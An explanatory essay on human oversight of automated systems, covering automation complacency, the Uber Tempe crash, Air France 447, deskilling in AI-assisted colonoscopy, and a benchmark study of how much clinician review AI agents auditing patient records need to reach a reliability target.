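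Psychologists call insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works "automation complacency". Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how it develops in a simple flight simulation. Their 24 participants carried out two tasks by hand while automation monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch those that the automation missed. The automation always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants, always caught 9 for others, and alternated between 14 and 9 for the rest.

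At first, the groups did not differ significantly. From the second ten-minute block on, people whose automation alternated in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block, they were catching over 80 percent, while people whose automation had constant reliability still caught few. When the automation then stopped working entirely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

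The NTSB writes that better automation makes operators more complacent. In this experiment, operators were just as complacent when the automation's reliability was constantly low as when it was constantly high, so the cause seems to have been that reliability stayed constant. Even the better automation missed one fault in eight. A car that can drive for many miles without needing help is much more reliable, so the experiment cannot show what happens when failures are that rare.

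Competing tasks also affect how well people monitor automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. But this may not last. In a 40-minute simulated drive described in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants only had to watch for hazards, yet they detected fewer and reacted more slowly as time went on. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) gives the decline as 30 percent from the beginning to the end of the drive. Participants also found the monitoring stressful, so telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough.

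An occasional failure may not keep people alert for long. In the driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, 20 participants trusted the automation less after it failed, but their trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure. If the operator in Tempe became more cautious after the disengagement, that caution had plenty of time to fade during the 19 minutes of normal driving that followed.

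### What the Board blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains part of her behavior, but she had put the phone in place before the drive began, and by streaming a show she deliberately broke the rules as well as losing attention. The Board ruled out driving experience as a factor. Loss of manual skill matters more in the case of Air France 447.

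The Board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly and failing to counter complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and having one operator per car let it run more cars. The remaining operator had an extra task and no colleague who might have seen the woman or objected to the phone.

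Uber already had evidence that its operators were unreliable monitors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked video from its inward-facing cameras only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Without random checks, Uber could not estimate how often operators looked away, so it could not know the fallback accuracy h on which its design depended.

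After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The cameras would probably have exposed the phone use early in the drive, but they would not detect drivers who watch an obstacle and still fail to act, as happened on the test track.

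## Air France 447: control handed back to the pilots without warning

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone when she needed to brake, the two copilots flying Air France flight 447 were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. They had just altered course, probably to avoid storm clouds. One of them took over at once, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The most detailed account is the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigation bureau. It draws on the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed in 2011.

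### Why the autopilot disconnected

The Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that point forward into the airflow. A computer compares the pressure in each tube with the pressure of the surrounding air, and the greater the difference, the faster the aircraft is flying. Heaters keep ice out of the tubes, but at high altitude ice crystals sometimes enter faster than the heaters can melt them. The pressure in a blocked tube then falls, and so does the measured speed, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In the BEA's example, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show 97. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

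The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both. This works well when probes fail one at a time, but ice crystals can block several at once, just as one blackout caused many Waymo cars to request help at the same time.

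When the speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched from their normal mode to a reduced one. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal mode, software prevents this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In the reduced mode, the pilots get only a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall".

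By default, the engines held their current thrust. The crew had just reduced speed slightly, so the engines were running at 84 percent of their reference fan speed, but level flight needed 95 percent. The aircraft would have gradually slowed even if nobody had touched the stick.

### From the disconnection to the sea

The less experienced copilot was flying. The other copilot, who was monitoring, was supposed to identify the failure. The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier.

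| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot remarks that they have "lost the speeds". |
| 31 | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
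| About 60 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising level. |
| About 100 | The captain has just returned. The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 130 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the warning starts again. |
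| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose still pointing up. |

The icing lasted about a minute, but by the time it ended, the steep climb had created a much worse problem. At cruising altitude, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack sets off the stall warning. The climb slowed the aircraft, and the angle grew until the wing stalled. After that, only lowering the nose could have restored normal flight.

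The controls would have kept the aircraft nearly level if the pilot had left its pitch alone. He did have to correct the roll, because the aircraft banked by more than 8 degrees in two seconds. He was not used to how directly it responded to roll commands in the reduced mode. The BEA attributes his first pull on the stick largely to surprise. The blocked probes had also made the altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet, which he may have tried to correct. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said so and tried to extend the speed brakes.

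### A warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning depends on sensors that need enough airflow to measure the angle of attack. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle readings as invalid and switches the warning off, mainly to prevent false alarms. An A330 in normal flight never gets that slow. But flight 447 was falling with its nose up, at an angle of attack of about 40 degrees. So little air entered the speed probes from the front that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

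When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose again, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

The crew had already failed to react to 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, and the BEA considers that by the time the captain returned it was doubtless too late to recover. The warning's later silence therefore probably did not cause the crash. But the BEA also finds that the warning's stopping and starting made the situation harder for the captain to analyse, and he was the only pilot who had not been through the preceding confusion.

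An alarm that is either on or off cannot distinguish between a stall, no stall and no valid measurement. The software turned the stall warning off when it had no valid measurement, just as it would have if the stall had ended. Clinicians can make a similar mistake when they read a withheld score as "no disease", but they at least see a notice that the score is missing. A safer rule would keep the stall warning on until a valid reading showed that the angle of attack had returned to normal. The software had measured a severe stall seconds earlier, and a reading of 60 knots at 35,000 feet gave little reason to think it had ended. Such a rule could prolong a false alarm, so designers would have to test it against other sensor failures.

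A display can also mislead when it comes back. The flight director is a pair of green bars that show the pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when the speed readings became invalid and reappeared when two of the readings agreed, but by then they were guiding the pilot towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute instead of level flight. The BEA thinks that the bars looked trustworthy because they had come back, and that the pilot may have followed them. Unlike the flight director, the autopilot stays off until a pilot switches it back on.

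### A handover without a diagnosis

Airbus had built in a check for several blocked probes, and this check triggered the reduced mode. But the screen that lists faults showed no message about the speed measurements. It showed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some protections, in messages that quickly replaced one another. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the pilots' fear of flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

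The crew needed to know that the speeds were wrong and what to do until the readings recovered. A message might have read, "Airspeed unreliable, possibly ice. Ignore the flight director. Keep the wings level, hold the pitch and set cruise thrust." This wording is invented and untested. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included switching off the flight director, but the pilots had to recognise the problem themselves before applying it. They noticed within seconds that the speeds were wrong but never connected this with the procedure.

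The BEA studied earlier flights that lost their speed indications in cruise and found that none of their crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for this failure either. Almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft stayed close to the intended path, so Airbus, Air France and the authorities believed that the procedure kept the risk under control. The good outcomes hid the crews' low fallback accuracy, h. An organisation that counts only accidents will not notice that its people misjudge nearly every referral if most of those mistakes do no harm.

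### Training, coordination and the changes that followed

The two copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but at low altitude and without the stream of fault messages. They had practised stalls only early in their careers, at about 10,000 feet, knowing in advance that the stall warning would sound. The BEA found that neither had trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where the margins are much smaller. Simulator sessions followed scripts the pilots more or less knew, so they did not learn how surprise would affect their judgement or teamwork.

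Coordination broke down as well. The captain had left without formally saying who was in charge. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving his sidestick. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him to go down, but gave no target pitch or altitude, then turned back to the fault messages. Later the monitoring pilot took control without announcing it, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately.

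The BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on training, simulators, cockpit design and the relief of the captain. Regulators have since changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). An AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 but replaced it only after the crash.

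The French courts have disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' errors. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus because it could not establish that the companies' mistakes had caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", reasoning that the pilots' actions were part of a chain of causes that the companies could have broken. The ruling goes further than the BEA, which lists the crew's control inputs and failure to recognise the stall among the causes. Both companies said they would appeal.

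### Bainbridge's argument

Long before the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued that automation creates this kind of situation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written mainly about industrial plants, describes how designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. A person who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual because the process is behaving unusually, but they have had less practice and the failure adds to their workload.

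Bainbridge describes several things that people lose when automation takes over control. Manual skill declines without use, especially the timing and size of control movements, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. People who are not controlling a process also lack an up-to-date picture of it, which takes time to build. In some plants, manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Finally, the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, and their successors will not have had that chance.

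In terms of the reliability formula, Bainbridge predicts that h will fall below u_r, the accuracy people would have had on the same cases in ordinary work, and will fall further as coverage rises. People who have to step in only once a year get almost no practice at it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training.

The paper offers reasoning and references to other work but no new data. Flight 447 fits only part of its argument. The crew lacked a clear picture of the situation and had little practice. In the previous six months the captain had made 18 landings in 346 hours of flying, and the monitoring pilot 9 in 204. But they had never properly learned the skill they most needed, flying by hand at high altitude, and more practice at landing would not have taught it to them.

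### Tests on airline pilots

Simulator experiments support Bainbridge on both manual and mental skills, though not equally. For *Flying the needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots at one time, so it cannot show that any individual's skills declined, but the result is consistent with skills fading.

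Casner, Geven and colleagues found a different pattern in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), which tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Hand-flying may be easier to retain than these other skills, whose loss is harder to notice because pilots use them only when the automation is not doing those tasks.

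### The Polish colonoscopy study

In medicine, the much-discussed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in the colon at the end of 2021. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Once introduced, it was active on some days and inactive on others. The study compared the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma) for examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

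The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which made room for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or hurry could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed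 their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

The examinations with AI give these doubts some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the 28.4 percent found before AI was introduced. Trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 points on average, so if doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should be at least as high as before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. But the comparison is not decisive, because a general decline in how carefully doctors look would also lower both rates, as the software can only mark what the camera shows.

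The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, which could be due to chance, and from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors. By these figures, the five women accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Nothing suggests why women would lose skill faster, and a few doctors with unusually high rates at the start would probably fall back towards the average anyway. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

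### Later studies

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
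| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors were also learning the job over roughly two years, which could have masked a loss.

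Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If both results are right, the effect may be a habit of relying on the AI's marks, which fades once they are gone for good. That would be less serious than lost skill for a hospital that abandons the software, but just as serious for a referral system, where people keep alternating between cases with and without the machine's help.

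A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline while the software was in use elsewhere in the department. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that in the same study doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while doctors are using the software and has little to do with lost practice.

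The evidence on new doctors is sparse, although Bainbridge expected them to be most at risk. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one, which Budzyń and two co-authors themselves describe as a source of hypotheses. Bainbridge's claim is therefore well supported for pilots but unproven for doctors.

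### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors likewise have scheduled work with the AI switched off. They also propose keeping separate records of performance with and without the AI. These records would be useful even if the unaided practice were not, because they would show whether unaided performance is falling.

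The Polish centres had in effect already tried this. After introducing AI, they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and detection in those examinations fell. Either the fall had another cause, such as workload, or regular unaided work did not prevent it. The study therefore cannot be used to show both that AI erodes skill and that a few days without AI would preserve it.

Giving people routine cases for practice can add few errors where they are about as accurate as the machine. Suppose a machine keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and refers 200, and the hospital gives people 100 of the 800 for practice. If the machine is right on 99.5 percent of such cases and people on 98.5 percent, this adds one error on average. The practice improves overall accuracy if it raises h, people's accuracy on the 200 referred cases, by more than half a percentage point. The larger burden is on people's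 time, since they now decide 300 cases instead of 200.

Practice on routine cases maintains routine skills, though, and referred cases are often not routine. Hospitals could mix in old, difficult cases with known answers, which would also let them measure h. Pilots can practise difficult cases in a simulator. Bainbridge thought that a simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that training fast reactions required a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The BEA's criticism of scripted sessions supports this advice, but it is based on an analysis of one accident and earlier incidents, and does not show how much better pilots trained with surprises would perform.

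A gradual handover would give pilots time to find out what is happening, which practice cannot teach them in advance. Bainbridge proposed that automation should handle failures too fast for people, and that well-rehearsed responses could give people more time in slower ones. Flight 447 still had working measurements of its pitch and bank after its airspeed readings failed. Software could have used them to hold the wings level and the pitch steady for a minute, with thrust set for cruise, while the pilots read a message about the airspeed failure. That would have covered most of the time the probes were blocked. It would also mean trusting the automation just after some of its data had failed, so the software would need a reliable way to identify which measurements were still good. The case for a gradual handover rests on reasoning from accidents like this one, and engineers would have to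 test it with crews who were not expecting the failure.

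## AI agents auditing patient records: how much human review a reliability target needs

A hospital that wants AI agents to audit its patient records can test them on old cases before using them. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools to look things up. In the READY study, Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 such systems on 750 audit questions and calculated how many answers people would have to review for the agent and reviewers together to meet a reliability target. They measured the agents' accuracy but assumed that the reviewers were 90 percent accurate. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and would gain if more companies tested agents this way.

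### Four possible verdicts

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 25 audit questions written with clinicians. It applies each question to the real records of 30 patients from one large academic hospital. The agent must return one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous.

One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The answer is "yes" if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline. For a "no", the record must contain at least two measurements from those 48 hours, all below both thresholds. If the hospital measured creatinine only once and the value was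 normal, it may have missed a later peak, so the right verdict is "lack of data". If the patient was on long-term dialysis, the measurements exist but do not reflect the patient's own kidney function, so the right verdict is "medically ambiguous".

A correct "indeterminate" verdict means that the record lacks the information needed to classify the case. A clinician reading the same record could not classify it either, and the hospital learns that its monitoring had a gap. The decision to send a case for review is separate and depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong. READY can keep a "lack of data" verdict that an agent returns with 95 percent confidence, but may send a "yes" with 60 percent confidence to a person.

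Chatrath and colleagues found that a policy of referring every "indeterminate" verdict to a person sent 48.9 percent of cases to review, averaged over many reliability targets, compared with 53.0 percent for a policy that used only the agent's confidence. They had expected the first policy to waste reviewers' time. An "indeterminate" verdict was a useful warning because the agents were right only 49 percent of the time when they gave one, compared with 76 percent for "yes" and "no". If future agents become better at recognising indeterminate cases, this policy will send people many correct verdicts.

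### Choosing a threshold and testing it

Each agent had to output its confidence in its verdict as a percentage. Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. In the first half, they looked for the confidence threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while the whole system still met the reliability target, assuming reviewers were 90 percent accurate. They then applied the same threshold to the second half.

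The second half is necessary because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. To allow for this, Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half, so a target of 76 percent meant aiming for 81. On the second half, the estimated reliability had to clear the target even after a deduction for chance. Across a range of targets, 95 percent of the frozen thresholds passed this test, compared with 46 percent without the five-point margin.

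Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 shows how the test works. Its threshold sent 111 of the 375 cases to review and kept 264. By the published rates, 221 of the kept verdicts were right, or 83.7 percent. With that many cases, one can be 95 percent confident that the true accuracy on kept cases is at least 79.5 percent. The lower bound for the whole is therefore

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826,

which clears the target of 0.76. The formula makes no deduction for uncertainty about the reviewers, because their 90 percent is an assumption.

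The table gives results for seven of the systems at this target. The ranking score is the AUC, which here means the chance that a correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Ranking score | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
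| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, with about 103 errors each. But in the half of those cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 made about 31 errors and GPT-5.4 made 39. A person who reviewed the other half would see about 72 of Sonnet 5's errors and only 63 of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 therefore needed a stricter threshold, which sent a third more cases to people. With a target of 80 percent, the gap was wider, with GPT-5.4 sending 59.2 percent of cases to people and Sonnet 5 sending 41.6 percent.

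The near tie in accuracy was partly luck, and the two systems are less alike than it suggests. Over all 750 cases, Sonnet 5 was right on 73.9 percent and GPT-5.4 on 71.1 percent, but on the second half alone they were about six points apart. The six-point gap cannot explain the different thresholds, because Chatrath and colleagues chose those using the first half.

Sonnet 5 cost 92 cents per case to run, and GPT-5.4 cost 73 cents. Sonnet 5 needed 9.6 fewer human reviews per 100 cases, so the extra 19 cents per case pays off if a review costs more than about two dollars, as any clinician's review would.

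Accuracy and the ranking score were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems (a correlation of −0.12). Accuracy measures how often a system is right, while the ranking score measures whether its stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. Qwen 3.7 Plus had one of the lowest accuracies and the best ranking score. With only 16 systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4, so more accurate systems may still tend to have somewhat better ranking scores. But a buyer cannot infer a system's ranking score from its accuracy and has to measure it separately.

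### When most answers have the same confidence

A threshold can separate two cases only if their confidence differs. Google's Gemini models gave a confidence of 100 percent on up to 73 percent of cases, so no threshold can divide that group. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values. Its strictest usable threshold sent about a third of cases to review, which was not enough to reach 81 percent on the first half. The only stricter option was to send every case to review, which formally passed the test but left the agent with nothing to decide.

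The threshold that sent a third of cases to review would have passed on the second half, with a lower bound of 80.8 percent. Chatrath and colleagues could not switch to it, because choosing a threshold after seeing the test results would let luck affect the choice, which the test is meant to prevent.

Qwen 3.7 Plus had a milder form of the problem. Although it ranked its errors best, the threshold it needed sent 61.9 percent of cases to review and gave an estimated reliability of 87.4 percent, far more than the target required. The next usable thresholds sent far fewer cases to review but missed the target on the first half. When a system's confidence takes many different values, the threshold can be set so that reliability is closer to the target.

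### Why GLM-5.2 failed

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was as accurate on the first half as any system in the study and appeared to need the least review. Its estimated reliability on the second half was 76.2 percent, just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5 percent, was below the target.

By the published rates, GLM-5.2 kept 334 cases and got 249 of them right. Its reliability therefore depended almost entirely on its measured accuracy on those cases, which could be off by several points by chance, while its estimated reliability exceeded the target by only 0.2 points. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would raise the lower bound to only 73.6 percent, still short of the target, because they would handle only 10.9 percent of the cases.

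Despite the failure, GLM-5.2's true reliability may still be 76 percent or higher, but confirming such a small excess over the target would take roughly 80,000 test cases. The practical remedy is to have people review more cases. With a margin of 7.5 points instead of five, GLM-5.2 would have referred 32 percent of cases and passed.

### Reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time

No clinician reviewed the cases that the thresholds selected. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90 percent of them right, whichever cases they received. Overall reliability is a weighted average of that 90 percent and the agent's accuracy on the cases it kept. That accuracy was below 90 percent at every usable threshold, so no amount of review can raise overall reliability above 90 percent. The practical limit is lower because of the five-point margin. A target of 85 percent means aiming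 for 90 percent on the first half, and every system then sent more than 90 percent of its cases to people.

The same assumption implies that people working alone would do better than any of these arrangements. They would make 100 errors in every 1,000 audits. With Sonnet 5 there would be about 144 errors, though people would read only 296 of the cases. A target of 76 percent is also modest for an audit.

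For each frozen threshold, one can calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still passes. This break-even accuracy is

(target − share kept × lower bound on kept accuracy) / share sent to review.

The reviewers' break-even accuracy for Sonnet 5 is (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795)/0.296, or about 68 percent. It is 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, which leaves the reviewers almost no room to fall short. GLM-5.2 has no break-even accuracy because even perfect reviewers would not be enough. The figure is useful because a hospital can compare it with the accuracy of its own staff.

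The benchmark offers some evidence of how accurate reviewers might be. Three AI models set the reference answers by majority vote, and Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians check a sample. The clinicians matched the reference on 64 of 70 cases, or 91 percent. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80 percent of them, about the rate expected if each were right 90 percent of the time and they made their mistakes independently.

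Those are averages over all cases, though, and reviewers would get the difficult ones. The clinicians matched the reference on all 46 cases where the three models had agreed, but on only 18 of the 24 (75 percent) where the models had split two to one. If reviewers were right on 75 percent of the cases they received, only five of the 15 systems that passed would still pass with the same thresholds, including Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4. In the Dutch breast screening data, radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the software marked as uncertain, which makes the lower figure more plausible. But whenever the clinicians rejected the majority answer on a split case, they agreed with the outvoted model, so the reference may have been wrong in some of those cases.

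READY also recalculated the thresholds for weaker reviewers. When reviewers were 80 percent accurate, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to people to meet the 76 percent target. The share of cases sent to people rose from 39.2 to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 29.6 to 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5, but stayed at 22.4 percent for Opus 5.

Reviewers would probably see the agent's finished audit, which makes automation bias more likely. By the published rates, both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were right on only about 55 percent of the cases they sent to review, so a reviewer who approved everything would fall well short of either break-even figure. Suppose reviewers approve a random share of the agent's verdicts unchecked and are right on 90 percent of the rest. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if that share were as high as about 64 percent, but GPT-5.4's would meet it only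 if the share were no more than about 28 percent.

If a hospital tested its staff on 100 referred cases with known answers and they got 80 right, their true accuracy would very probably be above 72 percent, which is enough to meet the reliability target with Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.4, they would need to get about 88 right.

### Which audits the percentages apply to

The share of cases that needs review depends on the audit question. Averaged over the 16 systems, accuracy ranged from 92 percent on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals to 37 percent on a question that involved a severity score for pneumonia. A hospital that audits mostly pneumonia would need far more review than the study suggests. The benchmark's designers also deliberately sampled likely "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" cases for each question, although READY describes its mix of verdicts as natural. A hospital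 therefore can't expect the same proportions and would have to repeat the two-step test on its own cases.

Two of the three models that set the reference answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested. This could favour them, and GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 76.1 percent. Chatrath and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5's vote made no difference in the 556 cases where all three models agreed. Its vote could still have mattered in the other cases, which make up about a quarter of the total and include many of the hardest.

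A correct verdict can also come from a bad investigation. Clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts for each question, such as inferring that something happened from an administrative code alone, and an AI judge found at least one in 22 percent of all runs. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a verdict as successful only if it was correct and reached without these shortcuts, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53 to 70 percent. Under this stricter definition, Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6 percent of cases to meet the 76 percent target and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9 percent, so the gap between them shrank by almost half. The stricter definition is better for an audit that someone may later have to defend.

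### Do language models recognise when the record is insufficient?

In 150 of the 750 cases, the reference verdict was one of the two kinds of "indeterminate". All 16 systems often answered "yes" or "no" in these cases anyway, from 21 percent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 percent for MiniMax M3, another open-weight model. In the other 600 cases, which the record does settle, the systems wrongly answered "indeterminate" 7 to 17 percent of the time. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little.

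Some systems seem to abstain often enough, but not always on the right cases. Opus 5 gave a definite answer in 48 of the 150 indeterminate cases and returned "indeterminate" in about 63 of the 600 definite ones. It therefore used the "indeterminate" verdicts about 165 times, compared with 150 in the reference. By the same calculation, seven of the 16 systems used them at least as often as the reference. Encouraging these systems to abstain more would not be enough.

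In one case, a patient with cirrhosis was admitted with confusion caused by liver disease and had fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid can trigger such confusion, but the record showed no sample of the fluid, so nobody could confirm an infection or rule one out. Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict, with confidence between 78 and 100 percent. Of these, only GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the missing test, but it still answered "no" with 88 percent confidence. The three systems that correctly returned "lack of data" gave confidence figures of 95, 50 and 0 percent. The 0 percent came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have reported its confidence that there was an infection instead of its confidence in its verdict. A confidence threshold would send that correct verdict to a person and accept most of the wrong ones without review.

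Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 gave definite answers in 37 percent of the indeterminate cases, GPT-5.5 in 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 31 percent. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 38 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 42 percent, but the older and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so least often of all.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested models up to the generation of GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice medical questions. They gave some questions an option to abstain, removed crucial facts from others, and did both to a third set. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty and abstention rate much more than removing the facts did. Using larger models or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

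Machcha and colleagues recommend giving models an explicit option to abstain. Without one, a model has to guess when evidence is missing. But abstaining on a complete exam question is also a mistake, because the question has an answer. A model that responds more to the list of options than to missing evidence will make both kinds of error. The audit agents made both, even though they always had two "indeterminate" verdicts to choose from.

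### More computing, repeated runs and better calibration

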